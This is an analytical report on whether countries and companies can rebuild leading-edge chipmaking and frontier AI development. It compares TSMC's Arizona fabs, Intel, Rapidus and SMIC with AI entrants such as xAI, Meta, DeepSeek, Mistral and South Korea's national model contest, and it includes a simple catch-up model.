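TSMC says its planned US investment has grown from $12 billion in 2020 to $265 billion. It had committed $65 billion to three fabs before adding $100 billion in March 2025 and another $100 billion in July 2026. President Trump put the total at $365 billion when TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on 4 December 2026, but the company said it had not raised its commitment, as GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports.

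Direct federal grants cover little of this. The CHIPS Act of August 2022 set aside $39 billion for chip manufacturing and created a 25% tax credit, which Congress raised to 35% in 2025. In 2024 TSMC announced up to $6.6 billion in proposed grants, about a tenth of the cost of its first three fabs. TSMC had chosen Arizona two years before the Act became law, so the grants can't explain the original decision, but they may have encouraged the company to build more. The Commerce Department credits the latest $100 billion to the trade deal, while Wei attributes it to demand from American customers.

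TSMC's first Arizona factory took about three and a half years to go from groundbreaking in 2021 to commercial production, which Focus Taiwan dates to the fourth quarter of 2024. Counting from the announcement, it took about four and a half years. TechPowerUp says the same process takes about two years in Taiwan, though its figure of nearly five years for the Arizona factory is too long given these dates. TSMC blamed the slow pace on a shortage of workers who knew how to install its equipment, and sent technicians from Taiwan to help.

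Trial runs at TSMC's Arizona factory produced yields 4% higher than in Taiwan, according to Flaherty's *TSMC costs only 10% higher in the US*. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* describes yields in volume production as comparable to Taiwan's. Apple expects to receive more than 100 million chips from the factory in 2026. A new workforce can evidently match an established factory's yields when an experienced company brings the process, the customers and some of the staff.

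Later processes are arriving more slowly. 张, in *台积电法说会*, a transcript and summary of TSMC's October 2026 results call, gives the latest date for the second fab:

| Process | Volume production in Taiwan | Volume production in Arizona | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-nanometre | 2022 | Late 2024 | 2 to 3 years |
| 3-nanometre | End of 2022 | Third quarter of 2027 (planned) | About 4.5 years |
| 2-nanometre | Fourth quarter of 2025 | By the end of the decade (planned) | 4 to 5 years |
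| A14 | 2028 (planned) | No date | – |

TSMC first planned to start making 3-nanometre chips at its second Arizona fab in 2026, then delayed this to 2028 and later brought it forward to 2027. When the fab opens, TSMC will have been making 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan for almost two years, so Arizona will still be a generation behind. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, July 2026) reported that the company would move equipment into the third fab in September 2027.

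TSMC's Arizona operation earned more than NT$40 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026, only about 3% of the company's total, according to *台積電亞利桑那廠營運規模擴大 第二季營收突破400億元* (何, 2026). The City of Phoenix says Arizona will have around 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometres and below when all the announced fabs are complete. TSMC has given no completion date for the latest additions, and it is building 13 more advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan.

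Packaging is another gap. After a fab finishes the wafers for an AI chip, a packaging plant has to join the processor to its memory. TSMC still does most of this work in Taiwan, so some AI chips made in Arizona have to be shipped there before anyone can use them. The company began early construction of its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026. Until that plant opens, a blockade of Taiwan would interrupt the supply of those chips even if the Arizona factory kept running.

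### What production in Arizona costs

Estimates of how much more it costs to make chips in Arizona than in Taiwan vary widely. TechInsights, a firm that models chip production in detail, says in *The Chip Insider* that processing a wafer costs less than 10% more in Arizona. Silicon Wire's *TSMC Arizona Turns Profitable* cites another estimate of 2.4 times the cost in Taiwan, and suggests that the higher figures include construction while the lower ones mostly cover running costs.

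The low estimate is plausible for a mature factory. Equipment makes up more than two-thirds of the cost of a wafer (TechPowerUp, 2025), and equipment makers charge similar prices everywhere. If labour, buildings and other local costs made up the remaining third and were 30% higher in Arizona, the wafer would cost 10% more.

TSMC's accounts suggest a much larger cost in the early years. The company expects its overseas factories to reduce its gross margin by nearly two percentage points in 2026 and by three to four points over the next several years. TSMC's costs are about a third of its revenue, so a 10% higher cost for Arizona's wafers would lower the margin on those wafers by about three points, and the whole company's margin by only a tenth of a point. TSMC's other overseas factories contribute to the rest, but much of it probably comes from starting up new plants before they reach full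 volume.

TSMC Arizona's profits are a poor guide to what a wafer costs to make there, because they swing widely and depend partly on how TSMC divides revenue and costs between itself and the subsidiary. They fell from NT$4.2 billion to NT$41 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Arizona Hit by Q3 Profit Drop* (2025). Three quarters later they were just under NT$19 billion, nearly half of revenue.

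### Intel and the government's stake

Intel started its recovery from a stronger position than a newcomer, because it had never stopped making advanced chips. Pat Gelsinger, who became chief executive in 2021, promised five new processes in four years and planned to invest $100 billion through 2027. The board forced him out in December 2024, before the last of these processes, 18A, reached the market.

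Intel began volume production with its 18A process in Arizona in late 2025, about when TSMC began making 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan. The two processes use a similar new kind of transistor. 18A also supplies power from the back of the chip, a feature TSMC had scheduled for a later process, but TSMC's process fits more transistors into the same area. In October 2025 Intel said 18A yields were good enough to supply its own products but not yet to earn a normal profit.

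The US government has supported Intel more directly than TSMC. Intel won up to $7.9 billion in CHIPS Act grants in 2024. In August 2025 the Trump administration took a stake of about 10% in the company for $8.9 billion, of which $5.7 billion was grant money that Intel had not yet received, so most of the deal changed the terms of existing support instead of adding to it. The stake gives taxpayers part of any recovery, but it doesn't provide the outside customers Intel needs to fill its factories.

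Those customers have reasons to hesitate. Intel still designs chips, so a rival designer might worry that its plans will leak or that its orders will wait behind Intel's. Intel has begun separating its factories from its design business to reduce these fears, and American Affairs suggests that Intel may have to split into two companies. On TSMC's July 2026 call, an analyst said that several American companies were engaging with Intel and Samsung. Wei replied that a customer changing suppliers has to test the new process and adapt its designs, which takes about five years.

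Intel has also cut back its building plans. It announced a large site in Ohio in January 2022 and hoped to start production there in 2025, but in early 2025 it postponed the opening to 2030 or 2031. The delay shows the limits of construction subsidies, since Intel had little reason to finish a factory without orders to fill it.

### Rapidus and Magdeburg

Japan was a leading chipmaker in the 1980s, but by the early 2020s its own companies' most advanced logic process was around 40 nanometres, more than a decade old. Eight large Japanese companies founded Rapidus in 2022 to go directly to 2 nanometres. Rapidus licensed the process from IBM, which has sold its factories but still does chip research, and sent engineers to work with IBM's researchers in New York State. Rapidus started building a factory in Hokkaido in September 2023 and made its first working 2-nanometre transistors there in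 July 2025.

Rapidus built working prototype transistors in under three years, which is impressive but doesn't show that it can make millions of chips at an acceptable yield. It planned volume production for 2027 and expected to need about 5 trillion yen. The Japanese government had committed about 1.7 trillion yen by 2025 and planned to add more than a trillion. IBM can teach Rapidus how the process works but has never made 2-nanometre chips in volume, so Rapidus has to learn volume production, the most expensive part, for itself.

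Japan's alternative to Rapidus is TSMC, which already runs a factory there for older processes and plans to start making 3-nanometre chips at a second one in 2028. If both schedules hold, Rapidus will start production a year earlier with a newer process. TSMC's plan is far less risky because the company has made 3-nanometre chips since 2022.

Germany's attempt ended sooner. Intel announced a factory in Magdeburg in March 2022, and in June 2023 it raised the planned investment to more than €30 billion in return for a promise of almost €10 billion in subsidies. As its losses grew, Intel paused the project in September 2024 and cancelled it in July 2025. The subsidies would have covered about a third of the cost, a much larger share than TSMC's grants cover in Arizona, but they couldn't compensate for Intel's weak finances and lack of customers. Germany still expects a TSMC-led factory in Dresden,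 which will make older kinds of chips for cars and industry.

### SMIC and Huawei under export controls

China never had leading-edge fabrication, so SMIC has been catching up rather than rebuilding. Export restrictions have kept ASML's EUV machines out of China since 2019. The state has supplied plenty of money. Its national chip fund raised about 690 billion yuan in three rounds between 2014 and 2024.

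SMIC has relied on older machines that use deep ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength of 193 nanometres, compared with 13.5 for EUV. To make fine patterns with the longer wavelength, a factory splits each pattern into parts and prints them one after another. Each extra pass takes time and must line up almost perfectly with the one before, so costs rise and yields tend to fall.

The method worked better than many American officials had expected. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, about five years after TSMC began volume production of 7-nanometre chips. At the end of 2025 another Huawei phone used a more advanced SMIC process that approached TSMC's 5-nanometre generation of 2020 but was less dense. SMIC had advanced by most of a generation in a little over two years, but was still at least five years behind TSMC.

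Phone chips were also easier to make than AI chips, because smaller chips tolerate a higher rate of manufacturing flaws. Huawei designs AI chips for SMIC to make, but it also got many from TSMC through an intermediary before TSMC stopped the shipments in 2024. Huawei's early AI chip sales therefore overstate what Chinese factories could produce. Quantity remains the main weakness, as TSMC has a more than elevenfold lead in advanced capacity.

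Export controls denied China's SMIC the best machines, but they also gave it customers that couldn't buy elsewhere. Huawei has bought chips from SMIC that it would probably have ordered from TSMC if it could, and those orders gave SMIC the production volume a chipmaker needs to improve its manufacturing. Intel and Rapidus, by contrast, have had to compete for customers that can still choose TSMC.

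### Which goals countries have achieved

Governments often describe all these projects as bringing chipmaking home, but a foreign company's factory, a domestic company at the leading edge and independence from foreign machines are separate goals:

| Goal | Best example | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign company's factory on home soil | TSMC in Arizona | Achieved for advanced chips, but not for the newest process | About 4.5 years from announcement to volume production |
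| A domestic company at the leading edge | Intel in the United States | Close in technology by late 2025, but not in yield or outside customers | More than 4 years, starting from a few years behind |
| Independence from foreign machines | None | No country has achieved it | – |

The Arizona factory protects the United States against some interruptions in Taiwan, and it is subject to American law. But TSMC develops its processes in Taiwan and decides which ones to bring to Arizona and when. Wei said TSMC was open to several ways of cooperating with Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory, but would have to run the plant. A government that mainly wants a secure supply may find TSMC's control acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended incentives for allied companies as well as American ones, and easier access to skilled foreign workers.

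A country that owned the leading chipmaker would have more say over what comes next, but it would still depend on foreign machines. TSMC says its Arizona factory uses equipment from ASML and Tokyo Electron as well as from American makers. Intel needs ASML's machines just as much.

The United States once made the best lithography machines. Perkin-Elmer, a defence contractor, introduced a printing system in 1973 that greatly improved chip production. Its lithography business eventually passed to ASML, a Dutch company, while GCA, another American maker, closed in the 1990s after failing to raise money. Intel and other companies paid for early EUV research at an American government laboratory, but ASML turned the technology into a product. ASML still has a large plant on Perkin-Elmer's old site in Connecticut, so the United States and ASML depend on each other.

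Only China is seriously trying to replace every foreign chipmaking machine, because it has the least choice. Press reports in December 2025 described a Chinese EUV prototype that could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, while insiders expected 2030. ASML took almost two decades to go from its first prototypes to machines that chipmakers used in volume, even though it could buy lenses, lasers and other parts from specialists in several countries.

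## Has any developer reached the frontier from behind?

xAI is the one late entrant that has clearly reached the frontier. Elon Musk founded it in March 2023, and in July 2025 its Grok 4 scored slightly higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than any rival's model. Meta fell well behind in 2025 and was back within a few points of the leader by autumn 2026. Both companies are American. Chinese entrants have come within months of the frontier with far less compute, and developers in France, the United Arab Emirates and South Korea have tried to reach it but have not.

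### xAI

Musk started xAI with eleven researchers, many of them from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, so the company began with people who already knew how to train large models. It raised about $12 billion in 2024 and installed 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in a former factory in Memphis in about four months.

xAI used large amounts of compute to train its early models. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 3 took 3.5 × 10^26 operations, about 17 times as many as GPT-4 took. Grok 3 scored 138.7 on Epoch AI's index, while DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, scored 139.3 with roughly a ninetieth of the compute. The comparison is a little unfair to xAI, because R1 reasons at length before answering and that version of Grok 3 did not.

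Grok 4 came out on 9 July 2025 and scored 147.4, against 146.8 for OpenAI's o3, a difference well within the margin of error. Four weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 150 and, by Epoch AI's speculative estimates, took about an eighth as much compute to train as Grok 4. xAI had enough money and chips to draw level with o3 in 28 months, despite using its compute inefficiently.

xAI has found it harder to stay at the frontier than to reach it. According to Stanford HAI, it was second on the Arena leaderboard in March 2026, with 1,495 points to Anthropic's 1,503. But MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a copy of the Artificial Analysis ranking from 7 June, put Grok 4.3 in twelfth place, eight points behind the leader and below four Chinese models. Half of xAI's twelve founders had left by February. The company, now called SpaceXAI, recovered some ground with Grok 4.6 later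 in the summer.

### Meta's fall and recovery

Meta's Llama models were close to the frontier in 2024, but Llama 4, released in April 2025, was not. Its two versions scored 18 and 13 on the Artificial Analysis index of the time, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. A larger version, Behemoth, was due to follow, but Epoch AI cites reports that Meta discussed abandoning it for a closed model.

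Meta responded by buying talent and chips. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of its AI work. It hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, some on pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars or more. Its capital spending in 2025 was $72 billion, much of it on data centres.

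Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports that Wang's team at Meta built its first model, Muse Spark, in nine months. The model appeared in April 2026, a year after Llama 4. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gives it a score of 52, behind only the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. On Epoch AI's index, it was about level with an Anthropic model from February, a lag of two months. It was the first model that Meta released without its weights.

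Meta had made three more releases by September. The table compares its scores on the Artificial Analysis index with those of the leader and three other late entrants. The figures for July to September come from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026), *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) and *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), except Kimi K3's July score, which comes from Artificial Analysis' comparison of that month's releases.

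| Date in 2026 | Leader | Meta | xAI | Moonshot | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 60 | 51 | 54 | 57 | 51 |
| 5 August | 61 | 54 | 54 | 57 | – |
| 2 September | 66 | 62 | 61 | – | 60 |
| 13 October | 58 | 56 | – | – | – |
| 8 December | 65 | – | – | 47 | 42 |

Scores in the table can be compared within a row but not between rows, because Artificial Analysis revised the index during the period covered. Muse Spark 1.2, for example, scored 54 in August and 57 on the version in use in September. Measured within each row, Meta's gap to the leader fell from nine points to seven, then four, then two.

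The September score is for a version of Muse Spark 1.3 that only Meta's partners could use, and the version on general sale scored 61. The October score is for Muse Wonder Full. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) ranks that model ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5. Huxiu reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all of the top ten places by 8 December, so Meta had fallen behind again.

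Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes how the company rebuilt its AI work "from first principles" over fourteen months, and credits part of the improvement to scale. Meta trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, its gigawatt-scale data centre. It compared Muse Wonder Full with Muse Spark 1.3 on tasks like those used in post-training and on unfamiliar ones. Muse Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar tasks than its score on the familiar ones suggested, which Meta attributes to larger and stronger pretraining. Two models from one company are thin evidence, but the result would help explain why developers with little compute often do better on well-known tests than on new ones.

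### DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai

The three Chinese entrants began in different ways. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, had bought thousands of Nvidia chips before the American export controls. The fund's profits paid for the research, so DeepSeek at first needed neither customers nor outside investors. Yang Zhilin, who had studied in the United States and worked at Google and Meta, founded Moonshot in 2023. The company raised more than $1 billion in a single round in early 2024. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in 2019, and it had trained several generations of language models before ChatGPT made the field popular. The United States put Z.ai on its trade blacklist in January 2025.

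All three trained their 2025 models with similar amounts of compute. Epoch AI estimates 4.0 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek's R1, 4.2 × 10^24 for Kimi K2 Thinking and 4.4 × 10^24 for Z.ai's GLM-4.5. Each is about a fifth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4 two years earlier. Kimi K2 Thinking came out four months after Grok 4 and scored only 2.4 points lower, with less than a hundredth of Grok 4's estimated training compute. These figures leave out the compute used for experiments. Part of the efficiency also came from methods that others had invented and, if the American accusations are right, from distillation.

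DeepSeek came closest early on, when R1 lagged o1 by four months. It has since fallen further behind, with V4 Pro lagging by eight months on CAISI's scale. DeepSeek has done better on price. A chart reproduced on Willison's software blog shows V4 Flash scoring 50 on the Artificial Analysis index at about three cents a task. In July, Anthropic's Fable 5 had scored 60 at $2.75 a task. A company with few chips may reasonably prefer to compete on price rather than to build the best model.

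Moonshot's smallest lag was about five months on Epoch AI's index, in April 2026, and little more than five weeks on the Artificial Analysis index. Kimi K3 scored 57 on the latter in July, and the earliest model to score higher, Fable 5, was released on 9 June. This five-week lag is the shortest for any Chinese entrant discussed here. But Kimi K3 did much worse in government cyber tests, and Moonshot's next model was much further behind on a harder version of the Artificial Analysis index. Because the five-week figure comes from a favourable set of tests, four or five months is a fairer estimate of the closest these companies have come.

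Z.ai's best model of spring 2026 also lagged by about five months on Epoch AI's index. But Tang Jie of Z.ai had said early in the year that the gap between American and Chinese AI might be "actually widening".

### Entrants that gave up

Several developers stopped trying to reach the frontier, and they are easier to forget than those that succeeded. Inflection AI, an American start-up, raised about $1.5 billion and announced in March 2024 that its newest model nearly matched GPT-4. Within two weeks, Microsoft had hired two of Inflection's founders and most of its staff. In China, 01.AI stopped training very large models in early 2025 and switched to business applications, while Baichuan concentrated on medicine. Aleph Alpha, once Germany's best-known language-model developer, moved in 2024 to software that helps organisations use other companies' models.

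These exits did little harm to the United States and China. Inflection's researchers went to another American company, and several Chinese rivals were ahead of 01.AI when it stopped. Germany had no other developer to take Aleph Alpha's place.

### Mistral and Falcon

Mistral started with an experienced team. Arthur Mensch had worked at Google DeepMind, and his two co-founders had worked on Meta's first Llama model. They founded the company in Paris in April 2023 and raised €105 million within weeks. In February 2024, Mistral described its Large model as second only to GPT-4 among models that anyone could buy access to, but GPT-4 was by then eleven months old.

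Mistral Medium 3, from May 2025, scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index. In Epoch's figures for models that don't reason at length, it was about level with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, so it lagged by more than six months. OpenAI's o3, which does reason at length, was already 12 points higher. In September 2025 Mistral raised €1.7 billion in a round led by ASML, the Dutch maker of chip machinery. It then trained Mistral Large 3 on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, a small fraction of the number xAI had in Memphis. In June 2026 the top fourteen models on the Artificial Analysis index were all American or Chinese.

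Mistral is the best evidence that skilled founders are not enough to catch up. It had people comparable to xAI's and started within weeks of it, but by the end of 2024 it had raised about a tenth as much money. It survives by selling to European companies and governments that want a supplier outside the United States, a business that doesn't require the best model.

The Technology Innovation Institute, a research body funded by the Abu Dhabi government, developed the Falcon models. Falcon 40B topped a well-known ranking of open models in mid-2023. In September the institute released Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens with up to 4,096 Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud. The institute placed its performance between that of GPT-3.5 and that of GPT-4, which had been released six months earlier.

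Falcon 180B took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train, at six operations per parameter per token. R1 took almost the same number sixteen months later, yet it rivalled a new class of American model, whereas Falcon 180B did not match GPT-4. Better algorithms account for some of the difference. If they halve the compute needed every eight months, each operation was four times as effective by the time of R1. The institute later concentrated on small models, releasing none with more than 34 billion parameters in the next two years. Abu Dhabi could have afforded to continue at the larger scale, so a shortage of money probably did not cause the change.

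### South Korea's contest

South Korea has made the most systematic attempt outside the two leading countries. In June 2025 its government launched a contest to build a national foundation model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). It chose five teams and planned to eliminate some after each round.

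South Korea cut Naver Cloud and NC AI from its national AI foundation model project in January 2026 (The Korea Times, *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*, 2026). Naver, the country's largest internet company, had built its model with a component from Alibaba's Qwen, and the ministry ruled that the model was not independent enough. The ministry then held another call for applicants and added Motif Technologies, a start-up, according to DigitalToday's *Motif Technologies joins Korea's indigenous AI foundation model project*.

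Han and Kim (2026), in *Second Round of Dokpamo*, give the scores from August on the Artificial Analysis index. Kim (2026) adds the overall marks out of 100, which also took account of experts and users:

| Team | Parameters | Artificial Analysis index | Overall mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 688 billion | 35 | 70.6 | Advanced |
| Upstage | 250 billion | 37 | 69.9 | Advanced |
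| LG AI Research | 750 billion | 31 | 69.0 | Advanced |
| Motif Technologies | 314 billion | 47 | 65.8 | Eliminated |

The contest eliminated Motif, the team with the strongest model and the one closest to the contest's own target. The index counted for only 25 marks, so Motif's 16-point lead over LG was worth four marks. Motif lost more than that in the user evaluation, in which 49 professionals and 184 members of the public judged how useful the models were. Even so, a government that wants its companies and offices to adopt a model has good reason to ask users.

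Even Motif was far from that target. The American leaders scored 61 to 63, and a team needed more than 57 to meet the 95% goal, according to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026). Motif had about three-quarters of the leader's score and was also below GPT-5.4, which was already on sale in early April, so it lagged by more than four months. The goal was very ambitious for a first attempt. Kimi K3 had only just met it in July, with 57 points to the leader's 60, and had fallen short again by early August.

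The contest did produce working models and trained people to build them. According to Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five*, Stanford HAI's revised count for 2025 includes eight notable Korean models, five of them from the contest. The United States had 50 and China 30. The count doesn't measure the models' quality, but few countries can train so many from scratch.

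In October the government announced a separate frontier project worth 4.7 trillion won, about $3.5 billion. In return for shares in the venture, it plans to spend 3.9 trillion won to provide 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won on training data (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). Private companies have to match the investment. The immediate aim is to compete with the leading Chinese open-weight models. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister responsible, said the contestants had told the government that competing at the frontier would need a project like this.

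*정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026) reports that the ministry intends to invite applications as soon as parliament passes the budget and to choose participants around February 2027. The contest will continue alongside the frontier project, with two finalists also due in February. In *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026), Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts that the contest should continue. He says companies and public offices will use the frontier model if it succeeds, which would leave the contest's models without a purpose. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, replies that many industries need cheaper, faster or more specialised models. Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker, rejects the government's explanation that the field had changed, arguing that American and Chinese AI was already advancing when the contest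 began.

The new project is large by Korean standards but small compared with frontier projects. If companies match the government's money in full, the total will be about $7 billion, less than Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026. If a leader trains on 100,000 similar chips, Korea will have a tenth as much compute. That would put Korea about 11 months behind if the leader's effective compute grows twelvefold a year.

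### What the successful entrants had in common

| Developer | Began | Money | Compute | Staff and methods | Smallest lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 2023 | About $12 billion by the end of 2024 | 5 × 10^26 operations (Grok 4, speculative) | Researchers from American laboratories | None (July 2025) |
| Meta | Rebuilding from mid-2025 | $72 billion of capital spending in 2025, for the whole company | Gigawatt-scale data centre | Existing staff, plus researchers hired from rivals | About 2 months (April 2026) |
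| DeepSeek | 2023 | A hedge fund's profits | 4.0 × 10^24 operations (R1) | Mostly Chinese-trained staff, own inventions and published research | About 4 months (January 2025) |
| Moonshot | 2023 | More than $1 billion in early 2024 | 4.2 × 10^24 operations (Kimi K2 Thinking) | Founder from American laboratories, published research | About 5 months, or 5 weeks on the July 2026 Artificial Analysis index |
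| Z.ai | 2019 | Investors, then a share listing in 2026 | 4.4 × 10^24 operations (GLM-4.5) | Tsinghua University | About 5 months (April 2026) |
| Mistral | 2023 | €1.7 billion in its 2025 round | 3,000 H200 chips (Large 3) | Founders from Meta and Google DeepMind | More than 6 months (May 2025) |
| Falcon | Large models by 2023 | Abu Dhabi government | About 3.8 × 10^24 operations (180B) | Published research, American cloud | About 6 months by its own account (2023) |
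| South Korea's contest | 2025 | About 40 billion won of chip rental per team for round three | About 1,000 B200 chips per team | Existing companies and start-ups | More than 4 months (Motif, August 2026) |

The lags come from different indexes and years, so differences of a month or two between developers mean little. The figures marked "more than" are minimums, so the true lags may be much longer.

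The size of the final training run doesn't distinguish the developers that succeeded from those that didn't. DeepSeek trained V3, the model underneath R1, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. A Korean team's 1,000 B200s calculate about as fast as 2,270 H800s. But the leaders' training compute has grown about fivefold a year, or roughly thirteenfold between R1 and the Korean results of August 2026. A cluster that could produce a near-frontier model in early 2025 is much too small now, and an entrant starting in 2027 will need far more compute still.

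Besides that one cluster, DeepSeek had chips for experiments and had trained earlier models to test its ideas on. The entrants that came closest released new models quickly and learned from each one, as Meta did with four versions of Muse Spark in five months. South Korea's contest made this harder by dividing chips among several teams and then cutting teams off just as they had gained experience. Ryu acknowledged that elimination had stigmatized companies, but said a shortage of resources had made the competition unavoidable.

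All five of the closest entrants also had backers willing to fund them long before their models could cover their costs, and either staff who had trained large models elsewhere or years of their own practice. Mistral had experienced staff and Abu Dhabi had money, but neither got as close, so staff or money alone is not sufficient.

Timing may have mattered too. xAI and DeepSeek caught up while every developer was still learning to build reasoning models, which, as Epoch AI points out, improved efficiency much more than most inventions do. An advance that large gives latecomers an opening because the leaders have less of a head start in it, but nobody can plan an entry around one. Eight cases, several of them chosen because they succeeded, can suggest which conditions help but not how often an entrant with those advantages fails.

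### Companies have recovered, but no country has had to

xAI could buy 100,000 of the best chips without an export licence, borrow and raise money in the world's largest capital market, and recruit from laboratories a short drive away. A developer in a country without these advantages would need another government's permission for the chips and would have to persuade researchers to emigrate. xAI's success therefore shows that the leading companies can't keep a well-funded American rival out. It says little about whether Japan or Brazil could do the same.

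The Chinese entrants are a better guide for other countries, because they worked with restricted chips and much less money. But China also has the world's second-largest stock of AI compute, a very large supply of engineers, and technology companies such as Alibaba that could invest in start-ups and rent them data centres. No other country except the United States has all three.

No nation has yet lost frontier AI capability and regained it. Britain is arguably a third producer of frontier models, since Epoch AI credits Google's Gemini models to both the United States and the United Kingdom, where DeepMind is based. But Google has owned DeepMind since 2014, so Britain does not control the company, though it has kept the researchers.

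Meta's recovery is the closest thing to a precedent. It took Meta about a year after Llama 4 to produce a model near the frontier. Throughout that year, Meta kept training models and still had its data centres and advertising income. It also hired many of the people it needed from competitors in the same country. A nation whose last frontier developer had closed would have no domestic competitors to hire from, and its former researchers might already be working abroad.

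## When can a country no longer rebuild a frontier AI industry?

A country can no longer rebuild a frontier AI industry when more money and a few more years would not bring it closer to the leaders. Six conditions could cause this: too few chips or too little electricity, costs that outgrow any budget, the loss of researchers, know-how that stays inside a few companies, an end to open weights and published methods, and AI that speeds up its owner's research. In late 2026, shortages of chips and money keep most countries out of frontier training, but both shortages can ease. AI that speeds up research could make a loss permanent, but it has not yet given any country a lead that others cannot close.

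### A simple model of catching up

Economists have long asked why some poor countries catch up with rich ones and others don't. Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps proposed in 1966 that the further behind a country is, the faster its technology improves, because it has more to copy, and that educated people speed up the copying. Moses Abramovitz argued in 1986 that being behind helps a country only if it has the "social capability", such as skills and sound institutions, to use what it copies.

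A simple version of this idea works for AI. Let G be the gap between the natural logarithms of the leader's and the follower's effective compute. The leader grows at a rate g and the follower at f + dG, where f is the growth from its own chips and research and d is how quickly it learns from the leader. The gap therefore changes each year by

g − f − dG,

and settles at G = (g − f)/d. Dividing that by g gives the lag in years.

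With illustrative values of g = 2.48 (twelvefold growth a year), f = 1.6 (about fivefold) and d = 0.6, the gap settles at 0.88/0.6, or about 1.47, and the lag at about 7 months, the same as China's average for 2023 to 2025. If d halves, the lag doubles to 14 months. If d falls to zero, the gap never settles and the lag grows by about 4 months a year.

The model also describes a country that drops out and returns. Suppose a country was level with the leader, stopped training for two years and then started again. The table shows its lag in months:

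| Years after restarting | d = 0.6 | d = 0.3 | d = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 1 | 16 | 21 | 28 |
| 2 | 12 | 20 | 33 |
| 3 | 10 | 18 | 37 |
| Long run | 7 | 14 | Keeps growing |

A country that learns quickly from the leader can close half the gap in two years. But learning alone never lets it catch up completely, because it has less to copy as the gap narrows. To catch up, it also has to spend enough on its own chips and research to raise its own rate of progress, f, to the leader's rate, g, as the company xAI did.

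The model treats d as fixed, but by Abramovitz's argument it should fall as a country loses its experienced staff. With the same g and f, a country two years behind needs a d of about 0.18 to avoid falling further behind. If d drops below that and the country can't raise it or f, the loss is permanent. Shortages of chips and money reduce f, while emigration, secrecy and an end to open weights reduce d. AI that speeds up the leader's research raises g.

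### Chips and power

China already faces part of this condition, because export controls restrict its access to the best chips and SMIC is at least five years behind TSMC. Each dollar buys about 49% more AI-chip performance every year, so a developer limited to five-year-old technology would pay about seven times as much for the same computation. With an equal budget, it would be about ten months behind a leader whose effective compute grows twelvefold a year.

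A country that is ten months behind has a serious disadvantage but can still compete. The supply of chips matters more, because a larger budget doesn't help if factories can't make enough chips. China can get enough only by expanding its own production, which takes years, or by persuading Washington to relax its export controls.

Most other countries can buy American chips if Washington allows it, as South Korea plans to do for its frontier project. Their access depends on their relations with the United States and could change within weeks. The United States has the chips but may have more trouble than China supplying power. A new data centre takes about two years to build, so money can solve a power shortage faster than a chip shortage if the electricity grid can meet the demand.

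### Costs that grow every year

Suppose a government will spend up to 1% of national income on a developer whose costs start at $5 billion a year. The table shows how long it could keep paying at the two ends of Woodward and Rogoyski's range for cost growth:

| Size of economy | Yearly limit | If costs double each year | If costs grow 3.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 trillion | $20 billion | 2 years | 1.1 years |
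| $20 trillion | $200 billion | 5.3 years | 2.9 years |

An economy ten times larger can keep up with rising costs only two or three years longer. The condition already holds for small economies, but not for the United States and China, because investors and customers there are still paying. No economy can sustain this growth in costs for long, though. Once costs level off, a rich country that had dropped out could save toward a fixed amount, so this barrier is probably temporary. But waiting is risky because the country's researchers may leave in the meantime.

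### Departure of researchers

The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017. This figure covers only arrivals, so it doesn't show that the American workforce has shrunk, but it does suggest that the workforce may shrink later. Suppose a tenth of foreign-born researchers leave or retire each year, and new arrivals used to replace them all. If arrivals then fell by 89%, the foreign-born workforce would be 36% smaller after five years.

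AI researchers already in the United States seem to stay. Epoch AI reports that the great majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions remain there, and that Chinese researchers still tend to see the United States as the most desirable place to work. Higher pay probably helps. The condition therefore doesn't hold for the United States today. It comes closer to holding for countries whose best graduates leave for American laboratories, though data on arrivals in the United States can't show how many people each of those countries has lost.

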